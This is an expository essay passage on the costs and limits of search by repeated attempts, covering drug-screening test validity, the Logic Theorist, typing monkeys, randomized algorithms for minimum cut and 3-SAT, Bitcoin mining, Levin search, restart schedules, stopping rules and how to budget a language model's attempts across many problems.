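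Several poor tests don't easily replace one good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case where a tenth of compounds would succeed in patients and each test on its own passes a tenth. With one test whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients, a company screens 14 compounds for each real success it finds. With three tests at 0.6, it screens 70, and a smaller share of the compounds that pass are real successes. Adding a second test can even lower the share of real successes if its results closely follow those of the first test but have little to do with results in patients.

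Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests get worse while science improves because a test that predicts well leads to effective drugs, which leave less reason to keep studying that disease. Research then moves to diseases whose tests predict badly, and researchers keep using those tests because they have nothing better.

The arithmetic is sound, but this account of the history is a hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of a test's validity are educated guesses at best, because nobody can give thousands of untested compounds to people. They criticise the rival theory that the easy drugs have all been found, partly because it relies on the difficulty of research to measure how hard the remaining drugs are to find. Their own theory has a similar problem unless someone can measure validity separately from the success of research. They also relied mainly on bell curves, though other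 distributions often gave similar results. They attribute the rise in drug approvals since about 2012 to better tests for some cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

The model also leaves out how hard each improvement is to make. Raising the correlation by 0.1 can be harder than increasing screening tenfold, because a company can buy more screening machines, but for many diseases nobody knows how to build a better test.

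## How many attempts cost and time allow

Even a perfect verifier doesn't help if the searcher has to stop before any attempt succeeds. The fourth premise of the argument from repetition assumes that the number of attempts has no limit. In a real search, the budget (money, computation and time) limits the number of attempts, so the searcher needs to know how many a success is likely to take and whether the budget covers them.

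In the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. The simplest method would have been to generate every possible proof in turn until one ended in the right theorem. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually type all the museum's books. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) estimated that this search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

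The Logic Theorist saved this time by using rules of thumb. It worked backwards from the theorem to be proved, and it tried substitutions only in known theorems of a similar form, about a tenth of those in its memory. It started with the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic, and was given the first 52 theorems of the second chapter to prove in order. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each.

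The rules of thumb cut the computing time from a thousand years to five minutes, a factor of about 100 million. Faster machines could have made up some of the difference. The computer of the day performed about 15,000 operations a second, and one a million times faster would cut a thousand years to about nine hours. But running times rose sharply with each extra step in a proof. If every extra step multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 100, a computer a million times faster can handle proofs only three steps longer in the same time.

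### What the universe allows

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what typing monkeys could achieve in a limited time. They assumed 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the present population, typing on keyboards with 30 keys. Each chimpanzee presses one key a second for a working life of a billion seconds, or just over 30 years. When one dies, another replaces it, until the heat death of the universe in about 10^100 years.

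| Text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the universe runs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5% | Practically 100% |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | Practically 100% |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| All of Shakespeare | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

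On these assumptions, the chimpanzees press about 6.4 × 10^112 keys in all. That gives them a 97 percent chance of typing a particular text of 76 characters, which is about one line of print. Their chance is 11 percent for 77 characters and 0.4 percent for 78. With a million times as many chimpanzees, the text could be only about four characters longer for the same chance of success, because each extra character makes it 30 times less likely.

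Computers are faster than chimpanzees, but they also have physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Suppose every one of those operations had been an attempt by UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks words blindly, to write its 1,000-token proof. The chance of at least one success would still be about one in 10^4,579.

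Borel, who introduced the typing monkeys, tried to say how small a chance must be before people can ignore it. By 1939 he had settled on one in a million on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale, as Shafer and Vovk (2006) recount in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, he based the first figure on the rate of traffic deaths in Paris, a risk people accepted without much thought, and divided it by a billion, roughly the number of people in the world, to get the second.

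The second threshold is lower because more people are exposed to the risk, so Borel was already allowing for the number of attempts. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) also allows for repeated trials. A searcher should therefore apply a threshold to the chance of success over the whole search. If each attempt has a 10^−15 chance of success, a search of a thousand attempts has a negligible chance of succeeding, but one of 10^16 attempts is very likely to succeed.

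### Where repetition is cheap

In some searches, a small chance per attempt is no obstacle. One example is the search for a minimum cut in a network, such as computers joined by cables. A cut divides the network into two groups, and the minimum cut is the one that breaks the fewest links. A network of 100 nodes has 2^99 − 1 possible cuts, so if only one is a minimum cut, a blind guess has about a one in 6 × 10^29 chance of finding it. *Extensions of Karger's Algorithm* (2021) uses this comparison to show what a better method achieves.

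David Karger's method is to choose a link at random, merge the two nodes it joins, and repeat until only two nodes remain. The links between those two form the cut. If the minimum cut has k links, every node has at least k links, because otherwise cutting off that node alone would break fewer. A network of n nodes therefore has at least kn/2 links. The first random choice falls on one of the k links in the minimum cut with a chance of at most 2/n, and the same argument applies to each smaller network that follows. For 100 nodes, the chance that the minimum cut survives every merger is at least

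98/100 × 97/99 × 96/98 × … × 1/3 = 2/(100 × 99) = 1/4,950.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows that each run on a graph with n nodes has at least a 2/(n(n − 1)) chance of finding the minimum cut. With 100 nodes, about 22,800 runs are enough to raise the chance to 99 percent, and an ordinary computer can do them in seconds. The searcher keeps the smallest cut found.

Computer scientists call this use of repetition amplification. Once the chance per run is large enough to make a 99 percent chance of success practical, near-certainty doesn't require vastly more runs. Reducing the chance of failure to Borel's cosmic threshold of 10^−50 takes about 570,000 runs, only 25 times as many as reducing it to 1 percent.

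### Where repetition is hopeless

The 3-SAT problem is a harder test of repetition. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that meet every condition. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking a proposed solution is easy, but 300 variables have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations of values.

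*A Full Derandomization of Schöning's k-SAT Algorithm* (Moser and Scheder, 2010) describes a simple method that Uwe Schöning published in 1999. The method starts with random values for the variables. It picks a condition that these values fail to meet, changes a randomly chosen variable in that condition, and repeats. If it has not found a solution after about 3n changes, where n is the number of variables, it starts again with new random values.

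At least one of the three variables in a failed condition must differ from its value in the solution, so each change has at least a one-in-three chance of correcting an error. From this, one can prove that a run starting with r wrong values reaches the solution with a chance of at least about (1/2)^r. Each variable starts out right half the time, which leaves the chance unchanged, and wrong half the time, which halves it. On average, each variable therefore multiplies the chance by ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4, and the chance per run is about (3/4)^n.

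For 300 variables, this is one in 3 × 10^37. Schöning's method is far better than blind guessing, but at a billion runs a second the average wait could still be about 10^21 years. The table compares how many runs each method needs for a 99 percent chance of success, based on the minimum chance per run that it guarantees.

| Nodes or variables | Karger's method | Schöning's method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,600 | 8.1 million |
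| 100 | 22,800 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 200 | 91,600 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 300 | 206,500 | 1.4 × 10^38 |

The chance that a run of Karger's algorithm succeeds shrinks polynomially, falling no faster than one over some fixed power of the problem's size. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the runs needed. For Schöning's algorithm, the chance shrinks exponentially, because each added variable multiplies it by 3/4. With a thousand times as many runs, a searcher can handle a network with about 32 times as many nodes, but a 3-SAT formula with only 24 more variables.

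The exponential method can still be the better choice for a small problem. For 50 variables, Schöning's method needs about 8 million runs, which is feasible, while a polynomial method whose number of steps grew as n^20 would need about 10^34 steps. The distinction between exponential and polynomial growth matters most to someone who expects to solve increasingly large problems.

A guaranteed minimum chance of success also makes repeated failures strong evidence that a task is impossible, which a language model's failures could not be. If a formula with n variables has a solution, each run of Schöning's method has at least a (3/4)^n chance of finding one. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) shows that the probability of R failed runs in a row is then at most about e^(−R(3/4)^n). After 8.1 million failures on a formula with 50 variables, the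 searcher can be fairly confident that no solution exists.

These figures describe the hardest formulas. Programs routinely solve practical ones with many thousands of variables, because such formulas have structure they can exploit. A better algorithm can also slow the exponential growth. PPSZ, an algorithm named after its four inventors, sets the variables in random order and guesses a value only when a limited amount of reasoning can't determine it. Each variable that doesn't need a guess halves the expected number of runs. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) proves that the running time of PPSZ grows roughly as 1.30703^n, compared with 1.33334^n for Schöning's algorithm. At 300 variables, this difference cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 400, to just under 10^35.

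Many computer scientists believed that some exponential growth was unavoidable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the worst-case running time of 3-SAT must grow by at least some fixed percentage with each added variable. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with faster algorithms, described in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. In the long run, the running time therefore grows more slowly than any fixed percentage per variable. This doesn't give the running time at 300 variables, but it shows that a method can need exponentially many attempts even when the problem doesn't require them.

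### Unlimited guessing with a verifier

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that someone with free and unlimited copies of a computer could solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the answer to one of these problems is yes, it has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and sudoku as examples of problems that are easy to check. Another class, P, contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly.

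The N in NP stands for "nondeterministic", which describes an imaginary computer that makes a copy of itself for every possible solution. Each copy checks one solution, and the computer answers yes if any solution works. The whole search takes only as long as a single check. For 300 variables, the computer would need 2 × 10^90 copies, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The argument from repetition would therefore hold for every problem in NP if copies took no time or resources. The P versus NP problem, which remained open in early December 2026, is whether an ordinary computer can always get the same answers quickly without the copies. It can for some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime. According to MIT Technology Review, mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found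 a fast method that put it in P as well.

Two recent results came close to the P versus NP question without settling it. The faster algorithms for 3-SAT still take more than polynomial time. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP (Root.cz: *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

Even free copies give an advantage only when a success has a short proof. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone could check its length, but proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004, according to Eurasia Review. The proof ran on many machines and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. No number of failed attempts to find a shorter route could have proved that none existed.

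### Bitcoin and encryption keys

Bitcoin mining is perhaps the largest search by blind repetition ever. To add a block of transactions to the shared record, a miner tries numbers until one of them, combined with the block's data and scrambled by a standard formula, gives a result below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, and anyone can check a success almost at once.

In late 2025, each guess by a Bitcoin miner had about a one in 6 × 10^23 chance of succeeding, far below Borel's terrestrial threshold. A guess still succeeded about every ten minutes because miners worldwide were making around 10^21 guesses a second. One machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would have taken about a century on average to succeed.

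Bitcoin miners succeed at regular intervals because the software adjusts the difficulty of mining. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it changes the target to keep the average time between blocks close to ten minutes. If miners install more machines, each guess becomes less likely to work. Nothing adjusts the difficulty of natural problems this way, so there is no reason to expect a hard problem to match the computing power available.

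An encryption key is harder to guess. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, equally likely strings of zeros and ones. If the Bitcoin network of late 2025 could test keys as fast as it makes guesses, it would need about 5 billion years on average to find one. A single Bitcoin guess is about as likely to succeed as a guess at a 79-bit key, so a 128-bit key is about 560 trillion times harder to find.

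For still longer keys, energy becomes a limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A computer that erased one bit for each of the 2^256 possible 256-bit keys would use more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Reversible computers could in principle avoid this minimum, but they would still need time to try the keys.

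All this assumes guessing is the best method. A mathematical shortcut could make the number of keys irrelevant, which is why a proof that P equals NP would worry cryptographers. In Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The proof might not supply a method fast enough to use.

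### Searching through programs

A computer can search for a program that produces a solution instead of guessing solutions directly. Leonid Levin described a way to do this in 1973. His method works for any problem with a verifier, and the searcher needn't know anything about how to solve the problem.

Levin search runs every possible program but gives shorter ones more time. Each program is a string of zeros and ones, and no complete program is the beginning of another. In round i, the computer runs each program of length L ≤ i for 2^(i−L) steps and checks any output. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's running time, and running all the programs in a round takes at most 2^i steps.

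Suppose that one of the programs has length L and takes T steps to produce a solution and check it. It will finish in the first round where 2^(i−L) is at least T. Since each round takes about twice as long as the one before, the total time up to then is

at most about 4 × 2^L × T.

The searcher doesn't need to know the program's length L or its running time T in advance. If the program has 20 bits and takes a million steps, the search takes at most about 4 × 10^12 steps, or 70 minutes at a billion steps a second. If it has 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, the search takes at most about 10^20 years.

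The factor 2^L stays the same as the problem grows, so in theory Levin search takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best program needs for any such problem. If P equals NP, Levin search already solves NP problems in polynomial time, even though nobody has identified the fast program it would use. But if that program has 1,000 bits, the fixed multiple is about 10^301. This guarantee is much like that of the argument from repetition, and it is useless for the same reason unless the program is very short.

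### What a hint is worth

The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a related proposal in 2026 for measuring how hard a proof is to find. It appears in Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a collection of responses to an OpenAI model's solution of a famous problem in geometry. Gowers's starting point is the length of the shortest series of hints, written as zeros and ones, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. He calls this idea, which came out of discussions with three colleagues, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". (The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it.)

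An expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof from the right hint. If difficulty is measured in hours and t is 1,000, a proof that needs a 10-bit hint has a difficulty of 2,024, and one that needs a 20-bit hint has a difficulty of about 1.05 million.

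He points out that this leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints. If the expert had to work for the full time t before abandoning each one, the total time would be closer to 2^k × t, which has the same form as the running time of Levin search. In practice an expert would abandon many wrong hints quickly, so the true total should lie between these two estimates.

The geometry problem concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs separated by the same distance could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model found a counterexample. Gowers imagines a book that gives short codes to the most commonly useful hints. The first hint might be to look for a counterexample, which would take only one bit. The next might be to generalise the best construction already known. A third, suggested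 by the mathematician Will Sawin, would direct the expert to a particular sequence of number systems, though the expert might still need more to finish the proof.

A short hint can still be very surprising. Most experts believed the conjecture, so "look for a counterexample" gave them more than one bit of information. If they put the chance of a counterexample at one in 16, the hint gave them four bits. A searcher who thought both outcomes equally likely would need only one bit, and without it would reach the right approach in an eighth as many attempts as the experts.

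Gowers, who says he is speculating wildly, guesses that the complete series of hints would be fairly short, and that an earlier breakthrough by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem would have needed a longer one. Nobody has written the book of hints, and its contents would depend on which experts it was for, so for now the measure is better for comparing proofs informally than for assigning them numbers.

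The idea of missing bits is more exact when the chance per attempt is known. A chance of 1/2^k means that the searcher lacks k bits of information, and each missing bit doubles the average number of attempts:

| Search | Chance per attempt | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|
| Karger's method, 100 nodes | 1 in 4,950 | 12 |
| A model that proves a conjecture once in 10,000 tries | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| Typing "Bananas" | 1 in 2.2 × 10^10 | 34 |
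| One Bitcoin guess, late 2025 | 1 in 6 × 10^23 | 79 |
| Schöning's method, 300 variables | 1 in 3 × 10^37 | 125 |
| Guessing a 128-bit key | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| UNIFORM, one particular 1,000-token proof | 1 in 10^4,699 | 15,610 |

A budget ten times larger makes up for about 3.3 missing bits, and one a million times larger makes up for about 20. The million-fold increase is roughly enough for a searcher that is 20 bits short, but it makes almost no difference to UNIFORM.

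The Logic Theorist shows how much a relevant hint can help. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, and failed with only the axioms. When the researchers added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in 15 minutes. But extra information could also slow it down. It took 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems, which led it into many dead ends, and only 15 minutes with the axioms and one useful theorem.

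Hints can also speed up 3-SAT. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability* (2025) considers a version of PPSZ that receives the correct values of some randomly chosen variables. If it receives the values of at least half the variables, its running time no longer grows exponentially. With 300 variables, blindly guessing the other 150 would take up to 2^150 attempts, but the known values let the program deduce most of them. A 150-bit hint can shorten a search by at most a factor of about 2^150, because a searcher without the hint could try every possible one.

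### When to start again

The cost of a search depends on how long each attempt lasts as well as on how many it takes. Suppose that a program finishes in one second 1 percent of the time and otherwise takes a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. If its user always waits for it to finish, the mean time is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1,000,000 ≈ 990,000 seconds.

If the user restarts the program every second with new random choices, each run has a 1 percent chance of finishing. It takes 100 runs on average, so the mean time falls to 100 seconds. The user has a 99 percent chance of getting an answer in under eight minutes.

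Restarting helps here because a run that doesn't finish immediately will probably take a very long time. It makes no difference if a run is equally likely to finish in every second, however long it has already lasted. But if every run takes exactly ten hours, someone who always restarts after nine will never finish.

Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues found in the late 1990s that real search programs often resemble the first example. They studied programs that fill in partly completed grids, similar to sudoku, by choosing entries and undoing them when they lead to a contradiction. Run times on a single puzzle had heavy tails, so a few extremely long runs dominated the average. A bad choice near the start could leave a program exploring a huge number of possibilities that all failed. Adding some randomness and frequent restarts made these programs much faster.

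A user often doesn't know when to restart. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 with a fixed schedule of run lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the schedule has completed two runs of one length, it adds a run twice as long. This divides the time about equally among the different lengths, so a bad length never takes up too much of it. They proved that if the best restart rule has a mean time of M, this schedule's mean time is at most a constant times M log M, and that no schedule chosen without knowledge of the run times can do much better in general. In the example, with lengths in seconds, its mean time is about 315 seconds, compared with 100 for the best rule and 990,000 for never restarting.

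Schöning's method also relies on restarts. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* explains that an earlier version by Christos Papadimitriou made one long random walk from a single starting point. Schöning's version stops an unsuccessful walk after 3n steps and starts another from a new point.

### Steps that have to wait

Running copies of a program in parallel can replace restarting it. If 459 computers each run the program from the first example for one second, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will finish. But even a million computers can't finish in half a second, because the fastest possible run takes one second.

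This limit is more serious when a search has several steps and each depends on the last. Suppose a laboratory has to get ten steps right. Each step has ten options, only one of which works, and testing an option takes 30 days. A laboratory that tests one option at a time, and keeps each working step before moving on, needs 1,650 days on average, or about four and a half years. With ten teams, it can test all the options for a step at once and finish in 300 days, but adding more teams would not shorten the search further.

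More teams can help only by testing later steps before the earlier results are known. If testing steps together also takes 30 days, 100 teams can try every pair of options at once and finish the project in 150 days. Finishing in 60 days requires 100,000 teams testing five steps together, and finishing in 30 days requires 10 billion teams. Each halving of the time squares the number of teams, so exponential growth soon returns.

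Running more attempts at once can't always replace a longer search, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Lenski's bacteria took more than 30,000 generations, or about 13 years, to evolve citrate use. A thousand flasks kept for one year would have given many more bacteria a chance to evolve it, but each population would have gone through only about 2,400 generations. Under the original conditions, the extra flasks would probably not have made up for the missing generations. Bacteria evolved the trait much sooner under different conditions.

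AI research can face the same delay. If a company needs the result of a three-month training run before it can design the next one, it can complete at most four runs a year. A million copies of a model could propose better designs for each run and analyse the results within minutes, but they would still have to wait for the training to finish.

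## When another attempt is worth its cost

A search can fit within its budget and still be a poor use of the money. Suppose that a success is worth V to the searcher and each attempt costs c, including the cost of checking the result. If the searcher knows the chance per attempt, p, then one attempt has an expected value of pV. It is worth making if pV is greater than c. (This assumes that the searcher cares only about the average gain. Someone who couldn't afford to lose the money might want better odds.)

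If a prize is worth $1 million and each attempt costs $100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning it, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average, ten times its cost. A failure changes neither the chance nor the cost, so another attempt is always worth making. The searcher therefore never stops before succeeding and, with enough money, is certain to succeed. On average, the search takes 1,000 attempts and costs $100,000, which leaves a gain of $900,000.

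Past spending makes no difference to this decision. After 10,000 failures, which happens in about one search in 22,000, the searcher has spent as much as the prize is worth and can no longer make a profit overall. They should still continue, because a success will cost another $100,000 on average and bring in $1 million.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares language models by this figure, and treats it as infinite when a model has no chance of solving the problem. Suppose one model costs a cent per answer and is right 1 percent of the time, while another costs $2 per answer and is right 80 percent of the time. A correct answer costs $1 on average from the first and $2.50 from the second. But if checking each answer costs ten cents, a correct answer costs $11 from the first and about $2.63 from the second,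 because the first model produces many more answers to check for each correct one.

If the money runs out after n attempts, the average gain is

(V − c/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

The first factor is the gain from an unlimited search, and the second is the chance of success within n attempts. A searcher with $100,000 can make 1,000 attempts, which gives a 63 percent chance of success and an average gain of $569,000. When p is known, a limited budget lowers the chance of success and the average gain, but it doesn't change whether the search is worth starting.

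### Buying attempts in advance

A searcher can't always wait for one result before paying for the next attempt. A laboratory may have to order all its materials at once, for example. If the searcher buys N attempts together, the average gain is

V × (1 − (1 − p)^N) − cN.

One more attempt helps only if the other N all fail, so it is worth pV(1 − p)^N. The best number of attempts is roughly the one at which this value falls to c:

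(1 − p)^N = c/(pV), which gives N ≈ ln(pV/c)/p.

In the example, pV/c is 10, so the searcher should buy about 2,300 attempts for $230,000, which gives a 90 percent chance of success. The average gain is $670,000, compared with $900,000 for a searcher who can make attempts one at a time. At the best N, the chance that every attempt fails is always about c/(pV). A prize of $10 million would justify about 4,600 attempts and reduce that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent, but no finite prize would reduce it to zero.

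Making attempts one at a time saves money but takes longer. If each attempt lasts an hour, 1,000 of them take about six weeks. A searcher who runs 1,000 attempts at once needs 1.6 such batches on average, which take less than two hours and cost $158,000. The extra $58,000 is worth spending if six weeks of delay would cost more.

### When to give up

A searcher who doesn't know p may have good reason to stop. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is solvable, with p = 0.001, and an even chance that it is impossible. The prize is still $1 million and each attempt still costs $100. A solvable problem produces n straight failures with probability 0.999^n, and an impossible one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is solvable after n failures is

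q = 0.999^n / (0.999^n + 1).

The probability q starts at 50 percent and falls to 27 percent after 1,000 failures and 12 percent after 2,000. The next attempt succeeds with chance 0.001 × q, so it is worth $1,000 × q. That exceeds its $100 cost only while q is above 10 percent, or equivalently while 0.999^n is above 1/9. The searcher should therefore stop after 2,197 failures, having spent about $220,000. Continuing past that point doesn't help, because each further failure lowers q and makes the next attempt worth less.

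If the problem is solvable, the chance that the first 2,197 attempts all fail is 1/9. A searcher who stops there therefore abandons one solvable problem in nine, although endless attempts would eventually solve them all. Stopping is still rational, even with money left, because the next attempt might succeed but costs more than that chance is worth.

A searcher who continued to 4,600 attempts would miss only one solvable problem in 100. But at the stopping point, the extra attempts have about a 9 percent chance of winning $1 million and cost about $226,000 on average.

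With even odds that the problem is solvable, the share of solvable problems that the searcher abandons is c/(pV − c). A larger prize justifies more patience:

| Prize | Failures before stopping | Solvable problems abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Never begins | All |
| $1 million | About 2,200 | 1 in 9 |
| $10 million | About 4,600 | 1 in 99 |
| $100 million | About 6,900 | 1 in 999 |

Someone who knew that the $150,000 problem was solvable would keep trying until they solved it, since each attempt would be worth $150. If they thought there was an even chance that it was solvable, the first attempt would be worth $75.

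A searcher may also have to give up on a problem they are sure is solvable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2), and a searcher who never stops is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose the prize is $1 million and each attempt costs $100. After 9,998 failures, the searcher has spent almost $1 million and the estimate has fallen to 1 in 10,000, so the next attempt is no longer worth its cost.

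Looking only one attempt ahead works in these cases because failures lower the estimated chance of success, but it can give the wrong answer when failures raise that chance. Suppose Maisy's three-digit safe contains $600 and each try costs her $1. Her first try has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it is worth only 60 cents, and by the simple rule she shouldn't begin. But each wrong code leaves fewer to try. She will need 500.5 tries on average to open the safe, so she can expect to gain about $100 from the whole search.

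### Which search to try first

A searcher with several options also has to decide which to try first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an uncertain prize. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but can keep only the best prize. Similarly, a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product will use only one of the methods it develops.

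Weitzman's solution gives each box a number called its reservation price. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price z satisfies

c = the average of (x − z), counting it as zero whenever x is below z,

where x is the prize in the box. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best prize she has found is above the reservation price of every box still closed.

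This rule can put a long shot ahead of a safer project. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies, with an interest rate of 10 percent per period:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time | One period | Two periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Value if researched alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 56 | 58 |

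The company should research omega first, even though alpha looks better in almost every way. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, which is still available if omega fails. In a similar example in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a searcher who opens the safer box first will want to open the other one whatever is in the first, so that order never saves the second fee. Starting with omega has only a small advantage in Weitzman's example, with an average gain of 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

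For a box that contains either V or nothing, the reservation price is V − c/p. If every box offers the same prize, Pandora should start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose one approach to a proof costs $100 and has a 20 percent chance of working, and another costs $1,000 and has a 50 percent chance. Either order gives a 60 percent chance of finding a proof, but starting with the cheap approach costs $900 on average, while starting with the expensive one costs $1,050.

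Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, that Pandora can't open several at once, and that she can't abandon a project halfway through. The first assumption is the biggest problem for repeated attempts, since a searcher often learns something from a failure that bears on the next attempt at the same problem. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best order for many of the ways a searcher might learn during the search.

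### Many problems under one budget

Pandora keeps only one prize, but a team working on several separate problems can collect a prize for each one it solves. If the team can afford every attempt worth making, the order of the attempts doesn't matter much. When money is short, each attempt at one problem leaves less for the others.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to work through such a list. In "solve-to-completion", the model keeps trying one problem until it succeeds, then moves to the next. In "Reset and Discard", the alternative the paper proposes, the model tries each problem once, drops the ones it has solved, and starts another round with the rest.

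The second method works better because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems on a list have a 50 percent chance of being solved per attempt and the other half have a chance of 1 in 1,000, but nobody knows which are which. The first attempt at a problem has a 25 percent chance of success. That chance falls to 17 percent after one failure and below 2 percent after five. One attempt at each of 1,000 problems would solve about 250. Solve-to-completion would solve about three with the same number of attempts, because it would soon get stuck on a hard problem.

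Meir and colleagues proved that giving each problem one attempt per round is the best way to divide independent attempts, whatever the mix of difficulties. Each failure on a problem lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed, so the problem with the fewest failures is always the best one to try next. The proof assumes that all problems are equally valuable and cost the same to try, and that the team can't tell in advance which are easy. A team that knows more should favour the problems with the highest expected value per dollar.

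They also showed that if the share of problems unsolved follows a power law with an exponent b between 0 and 1, the number solved under solve-to-completion grows only in proportion to the total number of attempts raised to the power b. On SWE-bench Lite, the collection of real software faults, they estimated b at 0.12 for an older coding agent. Doubling the number of attempts would then yield only about 9 percent more solutions, compared with twice as many under Reset and Discard with an unlimited supply of new problems.

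To test Reset and Discard on real results, they simulated it and solve-to-completion on 266 of the faults, using the 250 attempts per fault that Brown and colleagues had released. Reset and Discard fixed 5 percent of the 266 faults in 95 attempts, compared with 3,340 for solve-to-completion, and 25 percent in 922 attempts, compared with 16,165. Across all their targets, it needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and cost 18 to 38 times less.

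Solve-to-completion is a weak opponent, however, because few teams would spend their whole budget on the first hard problem they met. Meir and colleagues also tried moving on after two, four or eight failures. These are their results for a small model on 164 programming problems:

| Attempts before moving on | Solved after 164 attempts | After 492 | After 820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 85% | 88% |
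| 2 | 36% | 82% | 87% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 8 | 11% | 31% | 52% |
| No limit | 9% | 25% | 40% |

With enough money for five attempts per problem, a limit of two or four does almost as well as a limit of one, so most of the benefit comes from having any low limit. Every method solves the same problems given enough attempts, so the order matters only when the budget is small.

The theoretical advantage holds even if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its rates of accepting failures and rejecting successes add up to less than 100 percent. In the experiments, though, accepting failures narrowed the gap. When the verifier accepts a bad answer to a hard problem, solve-to-completion moves on to the next problem, which may be easier. With both error rates at 8 percent, the two methods had solved almost the same share of the programming problems after 820 attempts, about 81 percent.

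### Ignoring tiny chances

Every calculation so far multiplies the prize by its chance, however small the chance is. Some philosophers think people may, or even should, treat very small chances as zero. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and a puzzle called the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli's answer was to ignore very improbable cases.

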